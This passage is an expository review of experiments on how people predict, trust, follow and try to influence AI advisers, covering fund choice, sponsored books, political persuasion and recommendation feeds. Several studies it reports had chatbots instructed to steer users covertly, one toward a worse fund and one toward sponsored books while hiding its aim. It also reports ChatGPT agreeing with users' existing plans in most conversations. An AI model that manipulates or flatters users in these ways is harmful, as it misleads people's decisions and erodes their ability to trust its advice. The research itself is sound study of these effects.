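In the pot game, the instructions list the adviser's possible motives. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess what an AI would choose for them, and they tend to assume that its choices resemble their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions for small sums of money, such as how much to bet on a gamble, how much to give a stranger and how much extra money would make a month's wait worthwhile. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when told to decide for a human user. They made ten predictions, one about a problem they hadn't faced themselves, and earned a bonus for each within 10% of GPT-4o's answer.

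People made two separate errors when predicting what GPT-4o would choose. They expected it to choose like a typical person, and in every problem the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also predicted that the chatbot would choose much as they had, so someone who gave little to a stranger tended to expect the AI to give little as well.

People who used AI more often didn't predict its choices more accurately, and they showed no sign of projecting their own preferences onto it much less. A later group of 300 people predicted other participants' choices instead of the chatbot's. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their predictions were considerably more accurate because other people do resemble them.

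He and colleagues also show, in a theoretical model, how these errors can lead people to delegate too much. Suppose a shopper who picks a laptop without any research typically misses the right price by $150. An AI knows the market but chooses for the average shopper, who wants to spend $200 less than this one, so delegating would miss by $200. If the shopper thinks the AI shares half of their unusual taste, they expect a miss of only $100, so they delegate and do worse than they would have alone.

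Someone whose taste is $400 from the average would expect a miss of $200 under the same illusion, so they would choose for themselves and miss by $150. The person with the more unusual taste therefore ends up better off.

The other error, mistaking the AI for a typical person, can leave people worse off when the AI improves. Suppose shoppers who choose for themselves typically miss what they want by $150. The AI misses by $320 for every shopper, but shoppers anticipate only half of its error, so they expect $160 and don't delegate. If the developer reduces the AI's error to $280, shoppers expect $140 and delegate, and their typical error rises from $150 to $280.

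The size of the first error depends on the model, and GPT-4o answered without reasoning first. The second error may last longer, because it can occur however well a model behaves. If people with different preferences each expect the model to agree with them, and it gives them all the same answer, most of them will be wrong.

### How well people think language models reason

One task in that study was a number-guessing game that economists call a beauty contest, which is well suited to measuring what people think of each other's reasoning. In the version in Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and tied players share the prize.

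If the others choose at random, their numbers will average about 50, which suggests an answer of around 33. But if they reason the same way and choose 33, a lower number is better, and if they see that too, the best answer is lower still. The reasoning stops only at zero, the equilibrium. Few people choose zero, because they don't expect others to follow the argument all the way. How low a person goes therefore gives some idea of how well they think their opponents reason.

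In April 2024, 72 students played this game against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, and about 38% chose a higher one. Most of the difference came from the number of students who chose zero, which rose from 3 against people to 11 against the models.

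Of those 11 students, six explained that the models would be able to work out the answer or would know the game already. Four gave a reason the researchers hadn't expected, which was that the models would cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. The last expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. So even in a game designed to measure beliefs about reasoning, almost half of those who chose zero were thinking about motives. (Sharing the prize doesn't require zero, since any number works if all three players choose it.)

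The top sixth of students, ranked by how well they reasoned in other tasks, made more than a third of the choices of zero against language models, though the paper's figures for this group aren't fully consistent. People who can solve the game themselves may be more likely to assume that an AI can too.

The students overestimated these models. When the researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 the same problem, both chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Newer models may well play differently, but that wouldn't change the finding about what the students expected, since they didn't see the models' choices until the end.

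The order of the tasks weakens the evidence. Every student played against people first, so they may have understood the game better by the time they faced the models. In three of the four sessions, students had made several similar decisions before the human version of this game. In those sessions, the gap between the averages was only 4.1 and could have been due to chance. The share of zeros still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with so few students the increase was no longer statistically clear.

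### Taking advice on how to beat an opponent

People who think an AI reasons well might take its advice in a strategic game. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rock-paper-scissors. No strategy can gain an advantage over an opponent who chooses at random, but people fall into patterns, such as repeating a choice that has just won, and the algorithm in the study looks for these patterns. It had no reason to mislead anyone, so resistance to its advice mostly reflects doubts about its ability.

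All 176 participants first played 50 rounds against another person and then 50 against the algorithm, which beat about 60% of them. Half of the participants later played 50 rounds with the algorithm's help against an unaided person. In each of these rounds, they made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation and then kept or changed their choice.

Participants rejected the algorithm's advice 50.2% of the time when it disagreed with them. Always following the advice would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. Instead, participants who received advice averaged 50.13 points, where 50 is an even match. The half who rejected less advice did better than their opponents, and the other half did worse.

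People who saw the algorithm give more winning advice in the first five rounds tended to follow it more afterwards, and those who saw more bad advice over the first 20 or 25 rounds followed it less. The accuracy of their own first choices made no clear difference.

Participants also judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves. The table shows how often they rejected advice in the next round.

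| Result of the round | After following advice | After rejecting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21.1% | 55.2% |
| Draw | 28.1% | 56.3% |
| Loss | 33.4% | 38.9% |

When people followed the algorithm's advice and drew, they were more likely to reject its next recommendation than when they followed it and won. When they rejected its advice, they treated a draw like a win and kept rejecting, and they reconsidered only after a loss.

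The advice gave players an advantage of only four or five percentage points a round, so a player could easily go 50 rounds without noticing that it was good. Prior impressions may therefore matter a great deal. Participants who were more familiar with algorithms rejected less advice, while participants' earlier results against the algorithm had no clear effect on whether they took its advice. In the study by He and colleagues, however, people with more experience of AI were no better at predicting it.

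Players rejected advice more often when their opponent was a copy of the algorithm advising them. They might reasonably have worried that the copy could anticipate the advice, but the rejections alone don't show that this was their reason.

### When an AI decides for someone else

Some of the students in the beauty contest expected language models to cooperate. In a much larger experiment, people expected the opposite. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,905 people played five two-player games for money. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players, who still received whatever it earned. The other player knew this and could choose differently depending on whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding.

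| Behaviour towards the partner | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated when cheating would have paid more | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated when this paid only if the partner did too | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most common answer when both had to match | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth game, one player proposed how to divide a sum and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers offered about 6% less when ChatGPT would be responding. Letting the partner use seven short questions to adjust ChatGPT's decisions to their own personality didn't restore the lost earnings.

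Participants rated ChatGPT as somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT was making the decision, even though a person would receive the money, and this gap was larger (2.99 against 3.26). Some of the change in behaviour therefore reflects how people felt they should treat a partner who was using an AI, rather than what they expected the AI to do.

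Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that participants expected ChatGPT to be self-serving, but its choices were generally cooperative and generous. Their distrust was mostly misplaced, except in the matching game, where ChatGPT seldom picked the popular answer.

Participants behaved differently when they knew an AI was involved. When they didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected partners to delegate to ChatGPT often. Partners did so 41% of the time.

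This doesn't directly contradict the pot game, where compliance was, if anything, higher with computers. Guessers in that game were told fully how the computer worked, and they risked only a wrong guess by following it. Dvorak and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to risk their own money on a system whose rule nobody had explained. They were also choosing how to treat another person, which people don't do when they simply take advice.

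### Preferring an adviser without following it

People can also think highly of an AI adviser and still do what they would have done without it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot had no disclosed financial or political interest in the answer. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

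Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as much, gave more facts and more often explained its recommendations. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

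The evidence that advice made no difference is fairly weak, especially when comparing ChatGPT with no advice. In that comparison, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT had no effect as if it had one. An effect of a few pounds in either direction remains possible.

The advice may explain much of the result. ChatGPT endorsed what the user was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to users, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. An adviser that adapts so closely to the user's existing view is unlikely to change the decision, so the experiment doesn't show that people would resist an AI that pushed harder.

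Another weakness of the comparison with human advice is that only 64% of participants paired with a human adviser believed they were talking to a person, even though the researchers had promised no deception. When the analysis included only those who believed this, donations still didn't differ, and participants still preferred ChatGPT.

Participants noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with them, but this didn't make them suspicious. The more an adviser seemed to agree with a user's initial opinion, the less manipulative the user thought it was. This was equally true of human advisers and ChatGPT. The correlation doesn't show which impression came first, but if agreement makes an adviser's motives look better, an AI that gains from approval can win trust by telling people what they already think.

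## What people do when told that the AI has an interest

In the donation experiment, nobody profited from what ChatGPT told people. When somebody does profit, the usual remedy is disclosure, telling users that the adviser, or whoever runs it, has an interest in the decision. In principle, users can then discount or ignore the advice.

Recent experiments suggest that telling people an AI has an interest often has little effect on how much it influences them. A bank's chatbot was just as persuasive when investors knew that the bank had an interest, and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to which books people chose. But a warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive. These warnings gave people different information, which explains part of the difference in their effects.

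### Two funds, one of which is always worse

For *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked 2,300 people to choose between two fictitious index funds. Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods (400 units were worth £1) and decided how much to invest per period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Investors saw the fees only after making this decision. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

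Both funds tracked the same index, so only the fees determined which was better. If someone invests 45 units, Fund A puts 43 into the index and pays out 91% of their final value, or 39.1 units if the index stays flat. Fund B puts in 39 and pays out 97%, or 37.8 units. Fund A therefore pays more however the index performs. If someone invests all 100 units, Fund B is better, with 91.2 units to Fund A's 89.2. Fund B becomes the better choice between 66 and 67 units.

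One group of investors chose without advice. Others first chatted with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers picked one fund at random and instructed the model to steer undecided investors subtly towards it and never to admit doing so. In the neutral version, investors knew the model only as an AI adviser. In the bank version, they read that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice.

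The remaining investors chatted with a person who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. They too knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers. The table shows how often investors chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund | Average of the two |
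|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 63.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| Lay adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 60.3% |

Investors followed the bank's chatbot about as readily as the neutral one. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, investors using the bank's chatbot chose the better fund only 0.8 percentage points more often than those using the neutral one. The standard error is 4 points, so disclosure might have raised that rate by as much as 9 points or lowered it by as much as 7.

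The last column shows how investors would do if the adviser promoted each fund half the time. On that basis, investors chose about as well with the chatbots as with no advice, or slightly worse. They would do better with the bank's chatbot than alone only if it promoted the better fund more than 52% of the time. When the researchers asked the same model just to find the better fund, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 tests. An honest version might therefore have led investors to the better fund about 90% of the time.

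These averages combine investors who performed very differently. Without advice, people who invested 67 units or more chose well 87.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for people who invested less. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many investors simply pick the lower management fee, which is the right choice only for large investments. Anyone who always followed a randomly directed adviser would be right half the time, so such an adviser helps people who do worse than that on their own and harms people who do better. With the bank's chatbot, the smaller investors chose well 52% of the time and the larger ones 71%, averaged over both directions.

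The chatbots also moved investors more than the lay advisers did. Professionals did better than lay advisers, but only 200 investors spoke to a professional, so the figures for professionals are less certain.

The stakes were low. Given the fees and the exchange rate, a wrong choice cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence on average, and nobody could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. People might examine a bank's advice more carefully if it concerned their pension.

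### What a sophisticated investor could infer

The investors knew that the bank had an interest in one of the funds, but not which one. Suppose an investor believes that the chatbot always promotes the fund that pays the bank, and that this is equally likely to be either fund. The recommendation is then right half the time, so it is useless, and the investor should choose as if there were no chatbot. If all investors did this, they would choose well 63.7% of the time whichever fund the chatbot promoted.

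Actual investors behaved very differently, but they weren't necessarily naive. The instructions described the bank's bonus without saying that the chatbot would act on it, so an investor might reasonably have thought that the chatbot could be honest, in which case its recommendation would almost certainly be right. An investor of average skill who had to choose between the chatbot's judgement and their own should follow the chatbot if the chance that it is honest is above about 28%. For the larger investors, who chose well by themselves, that threshold is about 77%. Greubel and colleagues did not ask investors how likely they thought the chatbot was to be honest.

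Investors would learn more if they were also told which product the AI has an interest in promoting. Imagine that half of all bank chatbots are honest and always right, while the other half always promote the fund that earns the bank more. If investors know only this, they should expect any recommendation to be right 75% of the time. If they also know that the bank earns more from Fund A, they can be sure that a recommendation of Fund B is right, since only an honest chatbot would make it. A recommendation of A is right two thirds of the time. Investors whose own judgement is right more often than that can rely on it when the chatbot recommends A and still follow the chatbot when it recommends B.

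People do respond to information about which way an adviser is biased. Clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment knew which project paid the consultant more, and they were much warier when the consultant recommended it. Shoppers can often guess which product pays the seller more, because commissions usually rise with the price. Investors choosing between the two funds had no such clue, because each fund was cheaper in one respect.

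The lack of an effect is harder to interpret for two reasons. The bank version told investors both that the chatbot belonged to a bank and that the bank had an interest. If the bank's name made the advice seem more expert, it could have offset some of the suspicion. Investors may also have overlooked the bonus, since the instructions mentioned it in only one sentence and the comprehension questions covered only the investment decision and the amount of money available.

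### Sponsored books

A shopping experiment gave users more specific information. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored.

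Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. One version of the chatbot showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another also had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books were labeled "Sponsored". The last version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

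After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, showed them which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept the book after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
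| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chatbot, but active persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose one. So it matters whether a company such as OpenAI keeps ads separate from its chatbot's answers, as it says it does.

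People made sponsored choices 5.7 percentage points less often with the warning and labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment doesn't show that labels have no effect. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the researchers ran the version with labels about two weeks after the one without them.

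Most people did not notice the persuasion. Those who did were good at identifying which books the chatbot had favoured. Without labels, 80% of the books they named were sponsored, and even when the chatbot hid its aim, 68% were. Salvi and colleagues combine these results into a detection score, which counts people who noticed nothing as zero. The score was 17.9% for the persuading chatbot, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its aim.

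The chatbot lost much of its influence when it hid its aim. It praised sponsored books less and described the others more fully, and sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points. A seller who had to either label its promotions or disguise them would therefore have sold more sponsored books by labelling them. On these figures, a labelling rule would reduce sponsored sales only slightly and do little to protect buyers.

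### Whether the steering did harm

Participants kept their books at similar rates in all five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine interest, because people who had merely given in would presumably have taken the dollar. But around two thirds of participants did take the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most of them cannot have wanted their book very much.

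The explanation afterwards changed some minds. In the three persuasion versions, about one in six of those who had kept their book now took the money, compared with about one in thirteen of those who had used the search page and kept theirs. A few people switched the other way.

Following the chatbot was less clearly a mistake here than in the fund experiment. The software chose sponsored books at random, so they were on average about as suitable as the other books in the same search results, and a reader who didn't bother to resist the chatbot might have ended up with an equally enjoyable book. A sophisticated reader would ignore the chatbot's extra enthusiasm for sponsored books but would have no reason to avoid them. If everyone had done this, the share choosing sponsored books would have fallen to roughly 27%, the rate with the neutral chatbot. With labels it was still 55.5%, so the chatbot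 kept most of its influence despite the warning.

The fund experiment is better evidence of harm because the worse fund pays less in every case. Greubel and colleagues also cite Sabour and colleagues' *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025) among studies in which AI systems given an objective influenced people's decisions.

### A political warning that worked

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a warning that did reduce a chatbot's influence. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one popular belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that when an immigrant takes a job, there is one job fewer for citizens. ChatGPT then had three exchanges to persuade them of the economists' view, and was told to be as persuasive as possible without making things up.

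Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed (right for Democrats, left for Republicans). For half of them, the warning also described links between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the opposing party, and included a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. All of this information was factual, but the researchers selected it to suggest a strong political preference.

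Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points without a warning, by 0.93 points with the shorter partisan warning (a 23% smaller drop), and by 0.86 points with the longer one (28% smaller). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the longer partisan warning. The general warning had no detectable effect.

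The partisan warnings also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and the longer warning slightly reduced their general trust in chatbots. But the chatbot had been arguing for the view most experts hold, so making participants more sceptical left more of them with mistaken beliefs.

### Why some warnings have no effect

Disclosure may have reduced persuasion by the same proportion in the book and political experiments. In the book experiment, persuasion added 34.4 percentage points to the neutral chatbot's rate of sponsored choices, and the warning and labels removed 5.7 of them, or about a sixth. The reduction in the political experiment was around a quarter, but the uncertainty in both figures could account for the difference. With the bank's chatbot, by contrast, disclosure produced no sign of a reduction.

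Not knowing which way the adviser might lean explains the bank result well. Neither the investors nor the participants who read the general political warning were told the direction, and neither group became noticeably more sceptical. In the political experiment, people who were told the direction were significantly harder to persuade than those who read the general warning. This comparison is the most direct evidence on the effect of knowing the direction, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the warnings within one experiment.

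But the two kinds of political warning also differed in other ways. The general one mentioned developers' efforts to correct bias, which may have reassured people, while the partisan ones named an opponent. Direction also can't explain why the labels had so little effect, since they showed readers exactly which books the chatbot was promoting and more than half still chose one of those books.

Attention may also have mattered. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave their warning just before the conversation. Afterwards, 76% to 80% of participants in each group correctly recalled which bias, if any, it had mentioned. Greubel and colleagues disclosed the bank's bonus earlier, among instructions about fees, returns and payments, and did not report whether investors remembered it.

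### Whether people judge the arguments

Disclosure would also have little effect if people judged an adviser's arguments without considering who made them. In the fund experiment, both the chatbots and the human advisers mostly argued about fees, which were the only relevant consideration. Most investors sent just one message, and the chatbot's instructions limited each reply to three short sentences.

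Some evidence suggests that investors judged these arguments on their merits. On balance, the bank's chatbot persuaded 72% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund when it promoted the better one. When it promoted the worse fund, it persuaded 45% of those who would have chosen well. Arguments for the better fund were therefore more persuasive, although the people who were already wrong may have been less sure of themselves. Even so, investors who judged the arguments accurately would have followed the bad advice less often than this.

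Investors more likely judged advice by how convincing it sounded. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9, without information about who had given the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73. The chatbots' advantage over human advisers was 12.2 percentage points overall, but only 2.2 among conversations with the same rating. GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbots' advice, so its ratings may have favored its own style, but a different company's model gave similar results. When the analysis also accounted for features such as tone and length, a gap of 6.3 points remained.

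The political experiment shows that people judge an argument partly by which side they think its source favours. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it favoured their opponents, even though it had the same instructions in every group.

### Labels and the advice around them

Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the "Sponsored" label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot was telling them. They point out that the later explanation had almost the same effect on people who had seen labels as on people who hadn't. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, the explanation should have had less effect on the people who had seen them.

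The chatbot's methods make this connection hard to see. It praised the sponsored books, but it also added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot treated the alternatives this way, and this treatment predicted their choices better than praise did. Readers can't learn from a label on the sponsored book that the chatbot has played down the others. But the chatbot chose its methods in response to each conversation, so they may not have caused the choices.

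The models also behaved almost identically whether or not the books had labels. The main difference was that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which made the disclosure another reason to choose the book.

Readers' reports of bias are weaker evidence. About 60% of those who received the warning said they noticed no bias or promotional steering. Some may have missed it, while others may have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. Readers who know that a book is sponsored still don't know how much the chatbot has exaggerated, so they can't easily correct for it.

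### Political identity

The political warning may have worked because it made people defend their side. Participants who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, whereas people who had just stopped trusting it might have written less. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this pattern fits the theory that partisan conflict motivates people to resist evidence.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Strong partisans did not react significantly more than weak ones, and neither did people with greater hostility to the other party. Mentioning Altman's politics in the warning also made little difference. The experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences between these groups.

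The warnings seem to have made people distrust ChatGPT in general, whereas a sophisticated user would work out which arguments its bias would favour. For example, suppose a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves reads that ChatGPT leans right. If ChatGPT then argues that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, the Democrat should find it more credible, because it is arguing against its supposed bias. But DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings' effect persisted when they took account of whether a belief matched the participant's party.

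Commercial warnings might not provoke the same reaction. Few people feel as strongly about a retailer's commission as about the opposing political party, and participants in the book experiment showed little resistance when they saw the labels. Researchers could separate the effect of political identity from the effect of knowing which way the advice is biased by telling investors which fund pays the bank. If this reduced the chatbot's influence by a quarter, political identity would not be needed to explain the result.

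### What happens when human advisers disclose

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in 2005 that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave people worse off. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who kept it secret. Participants discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

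The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, as in the cheap-talk model. They also suggested that disclosure may make exaggeration feel more acceptable, since the other person has had fair warning.

The language models in the book experiment showed no such general increase in persuasion when labels appeared. Their instructions were fixed, and they had no chance to learn that labels might reduce sales. An operator that measured a drop in sales could tell its chatbot to push harder or train it on the conversations that still ended in a purchase. Disclosure could then produce the same exaggeration that Cain and colleagues found, without the chatbot feeling entitled to exaggerate. None of the experiments with AI advisers tested this.

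In the fund experiment, human advisers moved many investors towards the fund that paid them a bonus, even though the investors knew about the bonus. Because every investor with a human adviser knew about it, the experiment can't show whether people discount disclosed interests more for humans than for machines.

### When scepticism helps

A warning that reduces an AI's influence may still not improve decisions. The table shows how often investors would choose the better fund if a warning reduced the bank chatbot's influence by 28%, equally for good and bad advice. The longer political warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by that much.

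| How often the chatbot promotes the better fund | Without the reduction | With the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 51% |
| 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 80% | 79% | 75% |

Such a warning helps when most of the advice is bad and does harm when most of it is good. A warning that helped people reject only the bad advice would be better in every case, but they would need to know which advice to doubt.

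Current law often requires less than this. The European Union's AI Act generally requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Greubel and colleagues point out that this does not reveal whose interests the system serves or what its recommendations are meant to achieve. Financial rules go further. In the United States, for example, disclosure alone does not satisfy brokers' duty to retail customers, and brokers must also consider costs and reasonably available alternatives.

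## How people change their behaviour to influence the AI

Users can try to change an AI's advice by controlling what the AI learns about them. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry mention people who avoid clicking a link so that they won't see related ads, or who browse in incognito mode.

When users change their behaviour to influence an AI, the two swap roles in the cheap-talk game. The user now has private information about their own preferences, and the AI has to work out how much their behaviour reveals. But unlike messages in cheap talk, the user's behaviour directly affects what they get, so someone who ignores an interesting link doesn't get to read it. OpenAI matches ChatGPT's ads to the topic of the conversation, so a user could avoid travel ads by never asking about holidays, but would then get no advice about holidays.

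### A repeated game between a user and a platform

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a game with many rounds. In each round, a platform suggests something, such as a film to a viewer or a ride to an Uber driver. The user responds, for example by clicking on it or ignoring it, and both sides receive payoffs that depend on the suggestion and the response. The platform has a list of user types. After each response, it updates its estimate of how likely each type is to fit this user and chooses its next suggestion accordingly. The user knows this method, which the platform fixes before the game begins.

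A truthful user treats every round as if it were the only one and does whatever benefits them most. A strategic user works out how each way of behaving would affect the platform's eventual estimates, then picks the one with the best long-run result. Only the strategic user's behaviour therefore depends on the platform's algorithm.

In the main example, a site offers horror films and comedies and recognises three types of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy and those who click on anything. One user likes four in five of the horror films and one in five of the comedies. This user gains 1 from clicking on a film they like and loses 1 from clicking on one they don't. The site gains 1 from any click.

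A truthful user clicks on some horror films and some comedies, so the site treats them as someone who clicks on anything. It suggests horror and comedy equally, and the user likes half of the suggestions. A strategic user ignores every comedy, even the ones they would like. The site then treats them as someone who likes only horror and fills 99% of their feed with it, so they like and click on about 80% of the suggestions.

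Both sides gain from the pretence. The site has no category for someone who likes mostly horror, and the user makes up for this by imitating the nearest type that gets a good feed. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never lowers the site's payoff in this example, as long as the site keeps its algorithm. More generally, strategic behaviour helps the site when its interests are close enough to the user's.

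### Why the platform's data become unreliable

Problems arise when the platform wants to change which films it offers. Suppose it has ten horror films, eight of which this user likes, and ten comedies, two of which they like. The platform considers removing toxic films, which are six of the horror films the user likes and seven of the comedies they don't.

In the site's records, the user clicks on horror and never on comedy. Only two of the four remaining horror films appeal to this user, so the site predicts that clicks will fall from about 80% of suggestions to 50%. But after the change, the user does better by posing as a comedy fan, because they like two of the three remaining comedies. Clicks fall only to about 67%. If the user had been truthful, the records would have included the two comedies, and the user's behaviour wouldn't have changed with the algorithm.

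Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can even expect a change to its algorithm to reduce clicks when the change would increase them. They also show that predictions can fail badly even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can model nearly any behaviour. This is because a tiny change can make a different pretence the best one for users.

Adding user types can also backfire for the platform. If a new type matches the user's pretence more closely but leads to a worse feed, the pretence stops working, and the user may switch to behaviour that earns the platform less.

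Platforms can respond by tracking something users haven't thought to control, such as how long they pause on each post. Once users find out, they may start to control that too. This resembles the spiral in the cheap-talk model.

### What would make an algorithm trustworthy

Cen and colleagues call an algorithm trustworthy if users have nothing to gain from acting strategically and truthful users receive at least some minimum payoff in the long run. Without the second condition, a site that recommended only films everyone hates would count as trustworthy, because users couldn't improve its suggestions by pretending to have different tastes.

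The film site fails the first condition, and describing users more accurately might not be enough to meet it. Suppose the site adds a user type that clicks on 80% of horror films and 20% of comedies. Because the site recommends films in proportion to how likely the user is to click, a user of this type who clicked truthfully would get a feed of 80% horror and 20% comedy, and would like 68% of it. They would still get a better feed by ignoring comedies. The site would also have to change how it uses its estimates of the user's tastes to choose recommendations.

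Users may also act strategically because the platform can't see their mood or what they need that day. Cen and colleagues recommend offering a choice of feeds and letting users say when the suggestions are wrong. Both would let users tell the platform directly what they now have to signal through clicks. But the researchers accept that a platform may have little reason to build trust if it profits enough from strategic behaviour or if its users are unlikely to leave.

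### Testing whether people do this

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used a music player they built to test whether people change their behaviour to influence a recommendation algorithm. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay them. The player chose the songs at random, so participants' behaviour couldn't affect what they heard during the sessions.

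The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, one group in each half learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. A second group learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third group received no information about how the algorithm worked.

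Participants who thought the algorithm relied most on likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it relied most on listening time. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if they were giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

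Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but this can't easily explain why those who learned that listening time mattered rated about 3 fewer songs than those who received no information. Their instructions didn't mention ratings. They seem to have assumed that music services normally use likes, and stopped using them when they thought this one relied on something else.

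Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the description of the algorithm mattered more to people who expected to receive recommendations than to those who did not. This result fits less well with the theory that people rate songs to improve their own recommendations. Habits from other music services may have influenced both groups, or some people may have wanted to help the algorithm learn.

The experiment also doesn't show that people hide their tastes, since rating more songs reveals more about them. The evidence for hiding comes from a survey afterwards, in which nearly half of the participants reported trying to influence the algorithms they use in daily life. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. But the question gave examples of this behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

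Participants over 35 changed their behaviour in response to the instructions about as much as those under 35. People who often used music services responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations, perhaps because good ones mattered more to them.

### Attempts that miss

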